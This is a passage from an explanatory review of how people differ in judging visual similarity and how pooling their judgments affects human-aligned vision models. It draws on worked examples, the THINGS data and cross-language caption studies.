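The smaller number of students doesn't explain this, since the differences remained large when Higashi cut the LAPIS data down to the same size. But the two groups also differed in age, in how researchers recruited them and in the rating scale they used, so it's too early to attribute the result to culture. The comparison does show that the amount of disagreement depends partly on who is recruited. Measuring it only among the students would have badly underestimated it for the LAPIS raters.

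Photographs fell between faces and artworks, although the two photograph datasets gave different results. The 11,067 people who rated jokes agreed less than the raters in any other dataset. Allowing reversed weights still helped very little, so low agreement doesn't mean that people have opposite tastes.

Most of these tasks measured preferences or impressions, such as how beautiful a painting or how funny a joke is. Two people can see a painting the same way and still disagree about whether it is good. Only two of the ten datasets contain judgments of which faces look alike, and none contain judgments of ordinary objects like those in THINGS.

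Reversed weights also matter less for similarity than for preference. If every object's number for being an animal changes sign, the dot product of any two objects stays the same because the minus signs cancel. A person can like what others dislike, but judgments of which things are alike have no equivalent reversal. The finding that people weight shared dimensions differently is therefore more useful for a human reference, though someone still needs to test it on objects. Higashi also analysed existing data without preregistering the hypotheses, and settled on the four models after looking at the first dataset.

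### Is someone unusual in one task unusual in others?

The students rated fashion and landscape pictures as well as art, so Higashi could check whether the same students were unusual in all three. Students whose art ratings went against the shared direction were no more likely than others to go against it for fashion or landscapes. However, students who stayed close to the average in one domain were somewhat more likely to do so in the others, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.29.

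Köster's results for the Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer figures suggest that a person's susceptibility to one illusion is also a poor predictor of their susceptibility to another. People from one place can differ on a single figure too, as the Himba villagers did on the Coffer pattern. Neither result shows how stable these differences are, which would require testing the same people again.

If unusual judgments are mostly specific to the task, researchers can't use one quick test to identify people who will be unusual on every task. They would have to test people on the kind of judgment the model will learn.

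### Do age, sex and background predict the differences?

The 2026 odd-one-out study found that individual differences among 199 English speakers were related to age and sex, the traits researchers usually use to describe participants. *Age-Related Differences in Object-Similarity Judgment* (McKnight, 2022) compared about a million THINGS choices by workers aged 25 to 35 with about 700,000 by workers aged 50 to 60. It started from an earlier version of the THINGS model, which had 49 dimensions, and estimated how much weight each age group gave to each dimension.

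| Dimension | Weight, ages 25–35 | Weight, ages 50–60 |
|---|---|---|
| made of metal | 0.972 | 0.996 |
| food-related | 0.948 | 0.920 |
| animal-related | 0.898 | 0.911 |
| colourful | 0.944 | 1.002 |
| disc-shaped or round | 0.896 | 1.035 |
| long and thin | 0.898 | 1.041 |
| medicine-related | 0.862 | 0.756 |

Older workers relied more on some visible properties, especially shape. A dimension's weight applies to both objects in a pair, so its effect on their similarity is squared. Being long and thin therefore counted about 34% more for the older group ((1.041/0.898)² ≈ 1.34), while being an animal counted only 3% more. The dimensions that matter most in the model, such as metal, food and animals, hardly changed with age, so the two groups would probably agree on most triplets.

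McKnight counted 23 of the 49 differences as significant, but the threshold was lenient enough that about five would pass by chance. The test also resampled individual choices instead of workers. Some workers made far more choices than others, so a few very active workers could have influenced the results for their age group. The pattern for shape and colour is plausible, but it needs a test that treats each worker as one unit.

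McKnight also compared six-year-olds with adults, and the results weakly supported the older finding that children move from thematic grouping (a dog with a bone) towards taxonomic grouping (a dog with a bear) as they grow up.

People's first language can also shape how they hear accents, according to *Modeling individual mental representations underlying similarity judgments*. The researchers studied this with an odd-one-out method in which people share a set of features but prioritize them differently.

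By contrast, Higashi's personal profiles revealed very little about who the raters were. In the attractiveness data, a profile based on 40 faces predicted quite well how much someone preferred male to female faces. But when Higashi used the profiles to sort raters into four groups by sex and sexual orientation, only 33% were sorted correctly, compared with 25% by chance. In the LAPIS data, the profiles predicted people's taste for abstract art but not their age, sex or even stated interest in art. In two of the face datasets, Higashi could barely predict raters' race, region of ancestry, sex or age from their profiles.

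These findings are compatible with the ones on age, because older people may give shape slightly more weight on average while people of every age vary so much that someone's weight for shape is little help in predicting their age. Each profile also had only four numbers, so it may have left out weak traces of age or sex that didn't help to predict ratings. Still, a group of participants balanced by age and sex could easily consist mostly of people who judge similarity in much the same way.

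## What does a model learn when differing judgments are pooled?

Researchers usually fit a human-aligned model to everyone's choices at once. This produces one set of representations, so the model can't make different predictions for people who judge differently. What it learns depends on how people are divided and on whether researchers pool distances or choices.

### Ninety people against ten

Suppose 100 people choose the odd one out from the cow, the chicken and the grass. Ninety choose the grass and ten choose the chicken. A model that chooses the grass agrees with 90% of them. The noise ceiling is also 90%, because each of the ninety matches the majority of the other 99 people and none of the ten does. The model looks perfect because it reaches the ceiling, although it matches none of the ten people who chose the chicken.

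This wouldn't matter much if the ten had clicked carelessly. Suppose the same 100 people judge 100 triplets, and every triplet splits them 90 to 10. If the dissent is spread evenly, so that everyone is in the minority ten times, the model matches each person on 90 triplets. If the same ten people dissent every time, it matches the other ninety on every triplet and the ten on none. The overall score and the ceiling are 90% in both cases.

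A minority is even harder to notice in a dataset of mostly easy triplets. If only one triplet in ten requires a choice between kind and connection, and everyone agrees about the rest, the model scores 99% overall. It scores 90% for the ten dissenters, and the missing 10% could easily be mistaken for slight carelessness on their part.

The model's probabilities do reflect the minority's judgments. If we ignore the unlikely third answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives the majority's answer a probability of 90% and the minority's 10%. But odd-one-out accuracy depends only on which pair the model rates as most similar, so the 10% doesn't affect the score. A model that drew its answers at random in those proportions would sometimes reject the chicken, as the minority does, but it would match people only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that always gave the majority's answer would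 score higher, matching people 90% of the time.

The ceiling can also be too low when few people judge each triplet. For the Levels dataset, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each of five participants with the majority of the other four. Suppose three of the five reject the grass and two reject the chicken. Leaving out one of the three produces a 2–2 tie, and leaving out one of the two produces a 3–1 majority against that person. If a coin toss settles the ties, the average agreement is only 30%, although 60% of the participants gave the most popular answer. A model that also rejects the grass would score 100% on this triplet if it were scored against the most popular answer.

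This may partly explain why aligned models scored above human agreement on Levels. They did so even on triplets with two pictures from one category and one from another, where human agreement was 89.21% and the best aligned model matched the majority answer 93.24% of the time. Neither figure shows whether the same participants kept dissenting.

### An even split

If fifty people reject the grass and fifty reject the chicken, a single model fits their answers best by making the cow equally similar to both. Its probabilities then match the group's answers exactly, but they describe an undecided person, when all hundred people may have had a clear preference.

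The same data could also come from 100 undecided people. Some of the disagreement in Levels is probably indecision, since the aligned models' probabilities tended to be more even on the triplets that took people longer to answer. People with settled but opposite views would have less reason to answer slowly.

Training on probabilities instead of single answers, as Muttenthaler's team did for AligNet, preserves the fact that people disagree but not who disagrees with whom. To estimate the probabilities, the team used a model that learns an average position and a variance for each object on each dimension. They drew 50 sets of positions from this model and averaged the resulting choice probabilities. The model has no parameters for individual workers, so it can represent a lasting disagreement between two groups of people only as uncertainty about objects such as cows and grass.

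### What averaging distances does

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone aligned a vision model. In *multidimensional scaling*, a researcher turns similarity judgments into a map on which similar things are close together. Willem Heiser explains in a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society that researchers used to average everyone's judgments before making the map. They assumed that people used the same dimensions and differed only at random.

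In 1963, Tucker and Messick proposed instead identifying several "points of view" among the participants and making a separate map for each. According to Heiser (2016), an early application to colour judgments identified colour-blindness. But J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang complained that the method was little better than mapping each person separately, and that it ignored any structure the maps had in common.

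In 1970 Carroll and Chang published a method now known as INDSCAL, for "individual differences scaling". It places everyone's objects on one shared map, then stretches or shrinks the map's dimensions for each person. The squared distance between objects *i* and *j* for person *k* is

$$d_k^2(i,j) = \sum_d w_{kd}\,(x_{id}-x_{jd})^2$$

Here *x<sub>id</sub>* is object *i*'s position on dimension *d*, which is the same for everyone, and *w<sub>kd</sub>* is the weight person *k* gives that dimension. A weight of zero means that the person ignores the dimension. C. B. Horan had already proposed the formula, but Heiser notes that Horan did not estimate the individual weights. Carroll and Chang showed how to estimate them.

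In a small version of the cow example, the map has one dimension for kind and one for connection. The cow differs from the chicken by 1 on connection only, and from the grass by 1 on kind only. Someone who groups by kind gives kind a weight of 4 and connection a weight of 1, and someone who groups by connection does the reverse. The table shows the squared distances for these two people, then the averages for groups split evenly and 90 to 10.

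| Pair | Groups by kind | Groups by connection | Average, 50 and 50 | Average, 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow, chicken | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| cow, grass | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| chicken, grass | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The averages behave predictably because the positions are the same for everyone. For *m* people,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} d_k^2(i,j) = \sum_d \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_{kd}\right)(x_{id}-x_{jd})^2 = \sum_d \bar{w}_d\,(x_{id}-x_{jd})^2$$

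So averaging squared distances gives the same map with the average weights. In the group of 90 and 10, these are 3.7 for kind and 1.3 for connection. Horan used a similar result to argue that researchers could recover the shared map from averaged dot products.

It doesn't work for ordinary distances, though. In the even split, the cow is on average 1.5 from both the chicken and the grass, which are √5, or about 2.24, apart. On each person's map, these three points form a right angle at the cow because kind and connection are separate dimensions. On the averaged map, the angle is about 96 degrees, so the two dimensions look slightly related when they aren't.

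Even the undistorted average can hide what matters to people. If half of a group likes a property and the other half dislikes it equally, the average weight is zero and the property seems irrelevant, although everyone in the group cares about it. Weights can't cancel like this in INDSCAL, because it stretches each dimension by the square root of its weight, so the weights can't be negative.

### What pooling choices does

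The THINGS workers supplied choices instead of distances, and pooling choices has a different effect. Suppose that only two answers to a triplet are plausible, and that for one person the cow is more similar to the chicken than to the grass by a gap of *g*. The probability that this person keeps the cow and the chicken together is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

For a person with a gap of 4 this is 0.982, and for a person with a gap of 0 it is 0.5. If the two supply equally many choices, the pooled probability is their mean, 0.741. A model fitted to the pooled choices has to reproduce that figure, so it learns a gap of

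$$\log\frac{0.741}{1-0.741} \approx 1.05$$

But the mean of the two people's gaps is 2, which would give a probability of 0.881. The model learns only about half the average gap because making a strong preference stronger barely changes choices. If someone already picks the same answer 98% of the time, doubling the strength of their preference can raise that rate by at most two percentage points.

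Pooling choices can even reverse the result. Suppose 60 people have a gap of 2 in favour of the chicken, while 40 have a gap of 4 in favour of the grass. The average gap favours the grass by 0.4, but the chicken gets 53.6% of the pooled choices. Averaging distances takes account of how strongly people feel, whereas pooling choices works more like a vote.

However, workers who make more choices have more influence. If each of the ten dissenters in the first example made five times as many choices as each of the other workers, the dissenters would supply 36% of the data.

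A small gap in a fitted model is therefore hard to interpret. The pooled figure of 0.741 would also result if everyone had a gap of 2 but clicked at random 37% of the time. In comparisons such as McKnight's between older and younger workers, a group may get a lower weight for shape because its members care less about shape, or because they disagree more about how much it matters.

### A good fit to an average

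In *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, Ashby, Maddox and Lee (1994) argued that a model can fit pooled data very well without even roughly describing the people who supplied them. They found that standard scaling models often fit averaged similarity ratings excellently even when they failed to fit any individual's ratings.

They suspected that averaging makes the data more symmetrical. For example, one person might rate a cow's similarity to a goat as 5 and a goat's similarity to a cow as 3, while another does the opposite. Both averages are 4. Neither person's ratings fit on a map, where the distance is the same in both directions, but the averages fit perfectly. The odd-one-out task doesn't measure direction, so this distortion can't arise there, but a good fit to its pooled choices is still weak evidence about any one person.

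Averaging can also mislead researchers about the kind of map they need. Lee and Pope (2003), in *Avoiding the dangers of averaging across subjects when using multidimensional scaling*, describe a simulation in which Ashby's team generated noisy data with one rule for measuring distance. After averaging, a different rule could fit the data better. Lee and Pope propose comparing maps with a Bayesian measure that accounts for the number of dimensions as well as the fit. This could help researchers avoid the wrong rule, but it is less clear that it would help them find a consistent minority.

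The problem affects research on decision making as well as similarity. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* reports that Shi Xian Liew and colleagues found wrong inferences in earlier decision research, where researchers had ignored differences between people.

### Why researchers pool anyway

The best reason to pool judgments is that single answers are unreliable. If people share a view, pooling is a very good way to find it. Suppose everyone agrees that the grass is the odd one out, but each person clicks on something else by mistake 20% of the time. The majority of five people will be right about 94% of the time, and the majority of nine about 98%.

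Researchers also have little choice but to pool judgments when a dataset is as sparse as THINGS. Its workers judged less than half a percent of the possible triplets. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, any two objects appeared together in only about eight trials on average, usually with a different third object each time. To predict the remaining triplets, a model has to apply what it learns from one worker's choice about cows to another worker's choice about goats.

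Eight trials per pair are also very few for detecting a minority. If 10% of workers group by connection and eight workers drawn at random see a given pair, the chance that none of them belongs to the minority is 43% (0.9⁸). The minority's choices about other pairs can still influence the model, but only by shifting the dimensions that everyone shares.

More data of the same kind can't solve this. When the THINGS team more than tripled its dataset, its model's accuracy in predicting new choices by workers stayed about the same (64.60% before and 64.13% after). The extra data did give a more detailed picture of the shared view, improving predictions of similarity within a category, such as animals or vehicles, on seven of eight existing datasets.

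Pooling helps even researchers who want to model individuals. Higashi could estimate a person's weights from a few judgments only because the model had already learned the shared dimensions from other people. For face arrangements, blending a person's own data with the group average gave more accurate predictions than using the person's data alone, but it couldn't personalize predictions for pairs of faces the person had never arranged. Pooling to learn which dimensions exist is easier to defend than pooling to decide how much each should count, because people seem to differ more in their weights than in the dimensions they use.

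### When is an average a fair summary?

An average is a fair summary if people differ mostly at random. It can also be fair if they differ consistently but not by enough to change their answers. For example, someone who gives kind a weight of 4 and someone who gives it a weight of 3 will both reject the grass if both give connection a weight of 1. An average is misleading when the differences are large enough to change the answer and it repeatedly goes against the same people.

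This can be true of one part of a dataset and not another. In a triplet of two dogs and a spoon, kind, shape and connection all lead to the same answer, so even people who weight these very differently will agree. Researchers should therefore check the triplets in which different kinds of similarity conflict, instead of relying on one figure for the whole dataset.

The simplest check is to calculate the model's score separately for each person. Suppose 100 people each judge 20 triplets, and 10% of all their judgments differ from the majority's. If the dissent is random, each person will dissent about twice on average, and fewer than one person in 100,000 will do so ten times or more. If several people dissent that often, they are almost certainly either a real minority or careless participants. Researchers can tell the two apart by including easy triplets, because careless people will get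 some of those wrong too. Repeating the triplets on another day would show whether the dissenters' answers are stable.

Researchers can also compare models with and without personal weights, but the people they test must not have contributed to the group average. Higashi found that including a person's own judgments in the average would inflate the correlation for its predictions by about 0.03. In one of the face datasets, personal weights improved predictions by 0.043, so this mistake would have hidden most of the benefit.

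Even with a careful comparison of this kind, researchers can miss a small minority if they look only at the average improvement. Higashi simulated 500 raters, 10% of whom had preferences opposite to everyone else's. Allowing reversed weights improved the predictions by only 0.005 on average. One reason is that the simpler model can reproduce a reversal by learning the same property twice, with opposite signs.

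A more direct test worked much better. Higashi used each rater's own answers to measure how much worse the predictions became if that rater's weights could strengthen or weaken the group's preferences but not reverse them. The test flagged 10.4% of the simulated raters, almost exactly the true share. On real data, it flagged 53% of the people who had rated artworks, but only 3% of the raters in the face dataset that had the most ratings per person.

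Nobody seems to have applied this test to the THINGS choices. It would need some changes, because a minority in that data would more likely have unusual weights than reversed ones. The THINGS team suggests modelling individual participants, and the average worker made far more choices than Higashi needed for faces. But ordinary objects differ in many more ways than faces do, and few of a worker's randomly chosen triplets will set one kind of similarity against another. A reliable estimate for objects may therefore take many more choices.

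## Do aligned models carry the perceptual habits of one group?

The claim that a human-aligned model carries one group's perceptual habits has three parts: fitting moves the model towards the judgments in its dataset, judgments from different groups produce different models, and the finished model matches the group that supplied its data better than it matches other people.

There is strong evidence that fitting a model to human data changes it. There is reasonable evidence that data from different groups produce different models, but it comes mostly from image captions. Nobody seems to have tested a human-aligned vision model against similarity judgments from several countries.

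### Twenty networks, one set of choices

Avitan and Golan measured how much their twenty vision models changed when fitted to the THINGS choices. Some had been trained to sort pictures into categories, some to match pictures with captions, and some on pictures alone. For each model, they calculated the distance between every pair of the 1,854 THINGS pictures, about 1.7 million distances, before and after applying the fitted transformation. Then they correlated the models' distances with each other. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models arrange the pictures in the same way.

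The correlations were typically between 0.2 and 0.5 before fitting, and high for networks of every kind afterwards. Avitan and Golan conclude that alignment drives different models towards a shared geometry. All twenty networks also moved towards VICE, a model that learns from the THINGS choices alone and never processes the pictures. Inception-ResNet-v2 changed so much that its new distances correlated at only 0.38 with its old ones, compared with 0.83 for a version of CLIP that was already closer to VICE.

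The networks' scores converged too. Before fitting, the networks matched 36.9% to 53.7% of the human choices, averaging 43.2%. After fitting, they matched 50.7% to 59.6%, averaging 55.5%. These scores come from pictures that were not used in the fitting, so the networks had learned something general about which properties matter.

Some convergence was bound to happen, because all twenty networks had the same target. It would presumably have happened with choices from Nairobi or Osaka as well, perhaps with a slightly different shared arrangement. This is why a bias in the human reference matters more than a flaw in one network. Suppose that fitted model *m* gives two pictures the similarity

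$$s_m = h + b + e_m$$

Here *h* is the average judgment of people everywhere, *b* is how far the reference group departs from it, and *e<sub>m</sub>* is the network's own error. The average over *M* models is

$$\bar{s} = h + b + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_m$$

If the networks' errors are independent and about equally large, averaging twenty models shrinks the typical error to 22% of its original size (1/√20) but leaves *b* unchanged. A researcher who compares fitted models with one another will find that they agree, and could easily mistake the THINGS workers' habits for something universal.

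But the convergence isn't complete. The best fitted network was still about eight points below the noise ceiling, and this kind of transformation can only reweight and mix properties a network already encodes. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that after AligNet training, which changes the networks themselves, models were about equally well aligned whatever their design, original training data or original objective.

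### Do Japanese captions reveal Japanese habits?

The most direct test of whether different groups' judgments produce different models would fit one copy of a network to American choices and another to Japanese choices. The closest available experiments use captions instead.

Sabir, Azinovič and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, compared Japanese and English captions by vision-language models, which take in pictures and produce text. They expected the Japanese captions to be holistic and the English ones analytic, based on a theory that has done badly in large tests on people. They used 5,000 photographs, each with a clearly detectable object. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 wrote captions in both languages, and VILA-JP, a model built for Japanese, wrote them only in Japanese. GPT-4o then judged every caption, labeling it holistic if it began with the background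 and analytic if it began with an object. In one version GPT-4o first saw five random examples, and in the other it saw six, three of each kind.

| Captions | Judged holistic, random examples | Judged holistic, balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 19.22% | 19.80% |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 23.64% | 28.64% |
| Gemma 3 27B, English | 14.50% | 13.54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Japanese | 13.50% | 21.14% |
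| VILA-JP 14B, Japanese | 13.88% | 16.90% |

When the judge was given balanced examples, switching GPT-4o to Japanese raised the holistic share by 8.8 percentage points, multiplying the odds by about 1.6. The team reports no significance tests, but with 5,000 photographs a gap of this size is far too large to be chance. But the gap depends heavily on the judge's examples. With random examples, GPT-4o's gap was half as large and Gemma's was slightly reversed. VILA-JP, the only one of these models built for Japanese, began with the background less often than GPT-4o did in English.

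The judge also seems to have applied the holistic label too often. Three native Japanese speakers assessed 200 of the captions and labelled 17.75% of GPT-4o's Japanese ones holistic, compared with 29.00% for the judge. They didn't assess English captions, so it is unclear how much of the gap between Japanese and English captions would remain if people did all the judging.

Grammar is an even bigger problem. English can say "a motorcycle parked near a beach", but Japanese puts the describing phrase before the noun, so the beach comes first. Sabir and colleagues checked this by translating human captions by machine and judging them again:

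| Captions | Holistic, original | Holistic, in the other language | Holistic, translated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.34% | 27.54% | 15.20% |
| Japanese | 27.48% | 16.26% | 26.58% |

Translating the English captions into Japanese was enough to reproduce the Japanese score. The original gap was 15 points, but it falls to about one point (16.26% against 15.20%) when both sets have been translated into English. The team describes the Japanese captions as professional translations of the English ones. If so, these figures measure how much language alone can change the score, but not what Japanese speakers would have chosen to mention.

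Custom could also matter, because writers in one language may usually describe the setting first. GPT-4o may well process a photograph in much the same way whichever language it answers in. The results are therefore very weak evidence of any difference in seeing, though they are good evidence about the order in which captions introduce things.

### Comparing what captions mention

An earlier study, *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023), controlled for grammar better by translating every caption into English before comparing them. It used captions in seven languages for the same 3,600 photographs, all written under the same instructions. A program listed the objects, relations and attributes in each translated caption. Sets of captions from three languages mentioned 4.35 different objects on average, compared with 2.98 for sets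 from one language, and contained 66% more relations.

So speakers of different languages tended to mention different things, beyond the ordinary variation between writers. But the differences didn't divide East from West. Japanese sets contained the most relations (1.99), but German sets had almost as many (1.94), and Korean sets (1.59) were close to English ones (1.54).

Ye and colleagues then tested whether a model picks up these differences. They trained copies of one captioning model on the same 1,800 photographs, giving each copy captions from a different language, again in English translation. They scored the copies' captions for other photographs with SPICE, a 0-to-1 measure of overlap in content more than in wording. With training captions from a Google service, the copy trained on English captions scored 0.271 against English captions and 0.229 against Japanese ones. The copy trained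 on Japanese captions scored 0.212 against English captions and 0.266 against Japanese ones. Against each language's captions, the copy trained on that language scored highest, and the researchers report the same pattern with human-written captions.

This is probably the clearest evidence that one network, given the same photographs, becomes a different model depending on whose descriptions it learns from. An eighth copy, trained on an even mixture of all seven languages, came second on the human captions for five of the seven, behind the copy that specialized in that language.

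Developers often produce Japanese or German training captions by translating English ones, which keeps whatever the English speaker chose to mention. To correct for this, a follow-up by Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, had a language model rewrite English captions before translation, using a native speaker's caption of a similar picture as a guide. This raised a model's average success rate at matching pictures with native speakers' captions by up to 2.7 points, but the advantage over ordinary paraphrasing was at most 1.2 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from more varied captions, whether or not they resemble those of native speakers.

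In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) compared models that had the same image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers, but had learned from different text. They connected the encoder to either Llama 2, a language model trained mostly on English, or Baichuan2, one trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. The models named the emotion that a work of art evokes, and the researchers compared their answers with labels from English and Chinese speakers. They divided each model's score on the English speakers' labels by its score on the Chinese speakers' labels, so a ratio of 1 means that the model matched both groups equally well.

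With Chinese prompts, the ratio was 1.82 for Llama 2 and 1.16 for Baichuan2. With English prompts, it was 2.20 and 1.98. A lower ratio can come from a worse match with English speakers or a better match with Chinese speakers, and the two language models differ in other ways too. Still, the results suggest that a group's habits can enter a model through its text. If so, realigning the image encoder would leave part of the skew in place.

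### Has anyone compared a model with several populations?

The nearest test of similarity is in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024). People in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia saw a reference picture and chose which of two others showed a more similar object. Each of the 15,300 triplets had one judge per region. In all three regions, distances in CLIP and DINOv2 matched people's choices better than distances in the older Inceptionv3 did, and the team saw "little effect of geography".

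That is mildly reassuring, but none of the three models was human-aligned. The pictures also showed only six kinds of object, and each triplet compared objects of the same kind, such as bags. Participants therefore never had to choose between grouping objects by kind and grouping them by connection, the choice in which the grouping experiments found differences between societies. The study also had only 15 to 25 people per region and one answer per region for each triplet, so regional differences are hard to separate from individual ones.

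Another study did test a model trained on human judgments, though not judgments of similarity. Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, asked 1,000 people in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and the US to compare street scenes for qualities such as safety and beauty. The model had learned from older comparisons of this kind by people in 162 countries. Its typical scores for the positive qualities were 15% to 70% higher than people's, and the five countries' scores differed only slightly, so it was wrong in much the same direction for everyone. Some of the gap between the model and people may be an artefact, because scores from paired comparisons depend on which other pictures are in the set.

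Newer benchmarks don't necessarily make such comparisons easier. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, collected 2,875 similarity choices from 115 people recruited on social media and compared them with those of twelve models. Their system records choices and response times but not participants' countries, so nobody can break the results down by society. Tests of cultural knowledge are a poor substitute. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory*, write that these tests often reduce culture to naming or recognizing things. A model can give the Filipino name for a rice cake without grouping the cake with the same things Filipinos would.

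### Was the model skewed already?

Defenders of alignment can reasonably reply that an unaligned model isn't neutral either, because it reflects the pictures and captions on the web. When Ananthram and colleagues tested existing vision-language models, more than 90% did better on Western than on East Asian material in each task. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) reports that most models prefer an incorrect English caption to a correct one in another language. That may only mean that the models handle English text better, but such models are hardly neutral.

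Alignment could reduce this skew. An unaligned network that puts lizards near plants because of their colour is probably wrong by anyone's standards, so fitting it to almost any group should bring it closer to all of them. Alignment could also leave the skew unchanged if the skew comes from the language model, or if the network doesn't encode the properties that a neglected group uses. On triplets where groups disagree, alignment could increase the skew, because it moves the network towards the judgements of the people in the dataset.

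Adding another group's data doesn't guarantee an improvement either. When Ananthram's team added Chinese to the data used to connect Baichuan2 to the image encoder, the ratio for questions in English rose from 1.98 to 3.40. The model seems to have associated each language more closely with its own speakers.

### A test across populations

To find out which of these happens, researchers would have to give the same triplets to people in several countries and compare their choices with a model before and after alignment. If *a* and *b* are the model's scores for two groups, the change in skew is

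$$D = (a_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{after}}) - (a_{\text{before}} - b_{\text{before}})$$

The scores in this table are invented. Alignment raises the scores for both groups in every row, so we can't tell from the increases alone whether aligned models carry the perceptual habits of one group.

| Effect on skew | Group A, before and after | Group B, before and after | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces it | 45%, 60% | 42%, 59% | −2 |
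| Leaves it | 45%, 60% | 42%, 57% | 0 |
| Increases it | 45%, 60% | 42%, 53% | +4 |

People in one group may also agree with each other less than people in another, which would lower the model's score for that group even if the model were unbiased. Researchers should therefore report each group's score alongside that group's noise ceiling.

Testing a model on random triplets would hide most of the effect. Suppose that two groups favour different answers on only 5% of triplets, and that on every triplet 68% of group A chooses that group's favourite. In group B, 68% choose the same answer on the undisputed triplets, but only 25% do on the disputed ones. A model that always gives A's favourite would score 68% for A and about 66% for B, although the gap on the disputed triplets is 43 points. The test needs plenty of triplets where matching by kind gives a different answer from matching by connection,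 or where matching by shape gives a different answer from matching by use. If researchers choose these triplets by looking at people's answers, they should score the model against other people's answers, because some apparent disagreements will be due to chance.

The instructions must mean the same thing in every language. Since the mainland Chinese students in Ji's experiments answered differently in English and Chinese, some bilingual participants should do the task in both. The objects should be familiar everywhere, and the photographs should come from all the countries involved. Several people in each country should judge every triplet, and each person should judge many, so that researchers can tell a national difference from the effect of a few unusual participants. At least one group should come from outside the cities, where the illusion studies found the largest differences.

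A useful control would be a model given the same extra training without human choices, like the one Muttenthaler's team built for AligNet. Any change in skew that also appears in the control can't come from the human reference.

With enough answers, researchers could also fit a separate copy of one network to each country's choices and test each copy on every country's choices, as Ye's team did with captions. They should repeat this with two random halves of a single country's data to see how much two models differ for reasons other than culture.

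## How could a human reference be chosen?

When a judgment has a right answer, there is no need to choose a group of people as the reference. Whether two planks are the same length can be measured, so a robot that sorts planks should learn from measurements rather than from people's judgments, which the Müller-Lyer illusion can distort to different degrees. The exception is a model meant to predict people. A designer who wants to know whether two bars on a chart will look equal needs a model that makes the same mistakes as the people who will read the chart.

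Muttenthaler and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of the field. Researchers sometimes match a model to people because they want a better model of people, and sometimes because they hope it will then do another job better. A model of people has to reproduce their errors, which are unwanted in most other jobs.

There is usually no fixed standard for measuring similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that no single definition covers what makes things alike. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) give an example from Lawrence Barsalou, who found that people judged snakes and raccoons more alike when thinking of them as pets.

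A model's purpose can sometimes determine which human judgments it should match. Software that identifies animals for a vet should group the cow with the chicken, and software that helps a farmer order feed should group the cow with the grass. But developers release many vision models for general use, and somebody then has to decide whose judgments to use as the reference.

### Sampling more widely

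The obvious fix is to recruit people from more places and correct for any group that is still over-represented. To make the correction, researchers give each choice a weight equal to its group's target share divided by the group's share of the data. Suppose 80 of 100 choices come from one country and 20 from another, and the two countries should count equally. Choices from the first country each get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and those from the second get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Training then multiplies each choice's penalty by its weight.

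This makes the estimates less precise, because a few people now count for a lot. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted choices that would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_s w_s\right)^2}{\sum_s w_s^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.625^2 + 20 \times 2.5^2} = 64$$

So the correction costs more than a third of the data. It also can't help a group with no members in the sample.

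Wider sampling may change a human reference only slightly. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked 253 speakers of eight languages how strongly 207 words relate to 13 properties, such as colour, smell and emotion. A pattern common to all the speakers accounted for 65.78% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between languages for only 4.20%.

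That suggests a wider sample might barely change the average. But the words came from a standard list of basic concepts that most languages have a word for, and the participants came from cities, so the study probably understates the differences. Participants also rated words one at a time instead of comparing pictures.

The same ratings may help researchers decide where to recruit. Languages from places with similar climates had more similar ratings, even after the team controlled for geography, culture and the languages' history, whereas cultural distance had no reliable effect. The evidence is limited, because eight languages make only 28 pairs, and in one of the team's two analyses of text, culture mattered too. Still, researchers who want variety should perhaps recruit people from different climates as well as different continents.

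Setting the targets is also difficult. Counting every country equally gives one Icelander as much influence as thousands of Indians, while counting every person equally gives India and China together more than a third of the total influence. Neither option is neutral, but an uncorrected dataset also has weights, which depend on who happened to take part.

The more serious objection is that reweighting still produces one average, which can repeatedly fail the same minority. It also requires personal information, and Andrews and colleagues point out that data protection laws limit the collection and use of demographic attributes. They suggest using country of residence to diversify the people shown in photographs while collecting little else about them. The same approach could work for the people who judge.

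### Separate references for groups

Developers could instead fit a separate copy of a model, or just separate dimension weights, to each group and let users choose. This makes most sense when two groups reliably give different answers.

*One Label or Two?* describes such a case. English and Japanese differ in which objects share a name. Japanese, for instance, has one everyday word, *tokei*, for both clocks and watches. The researchers asked 31 English speakers and 29 Japanese speakers to rate how alike pairs of objects were, with lower numbers meaning more alike. Each pair shared a name in only one of the languages. Pairs with one English name averaged 3.84 among English speakers and 4.62 among Japanese speakers. For pairs with one Japanese name, the averages were 4.64 and 3.86. Each group rated pairs as more alike when they shared a name in its own language, so the difference can't be explained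 by one group simply using higher numbers. But the researchers chose pairs that the two languages name differently, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary objects.

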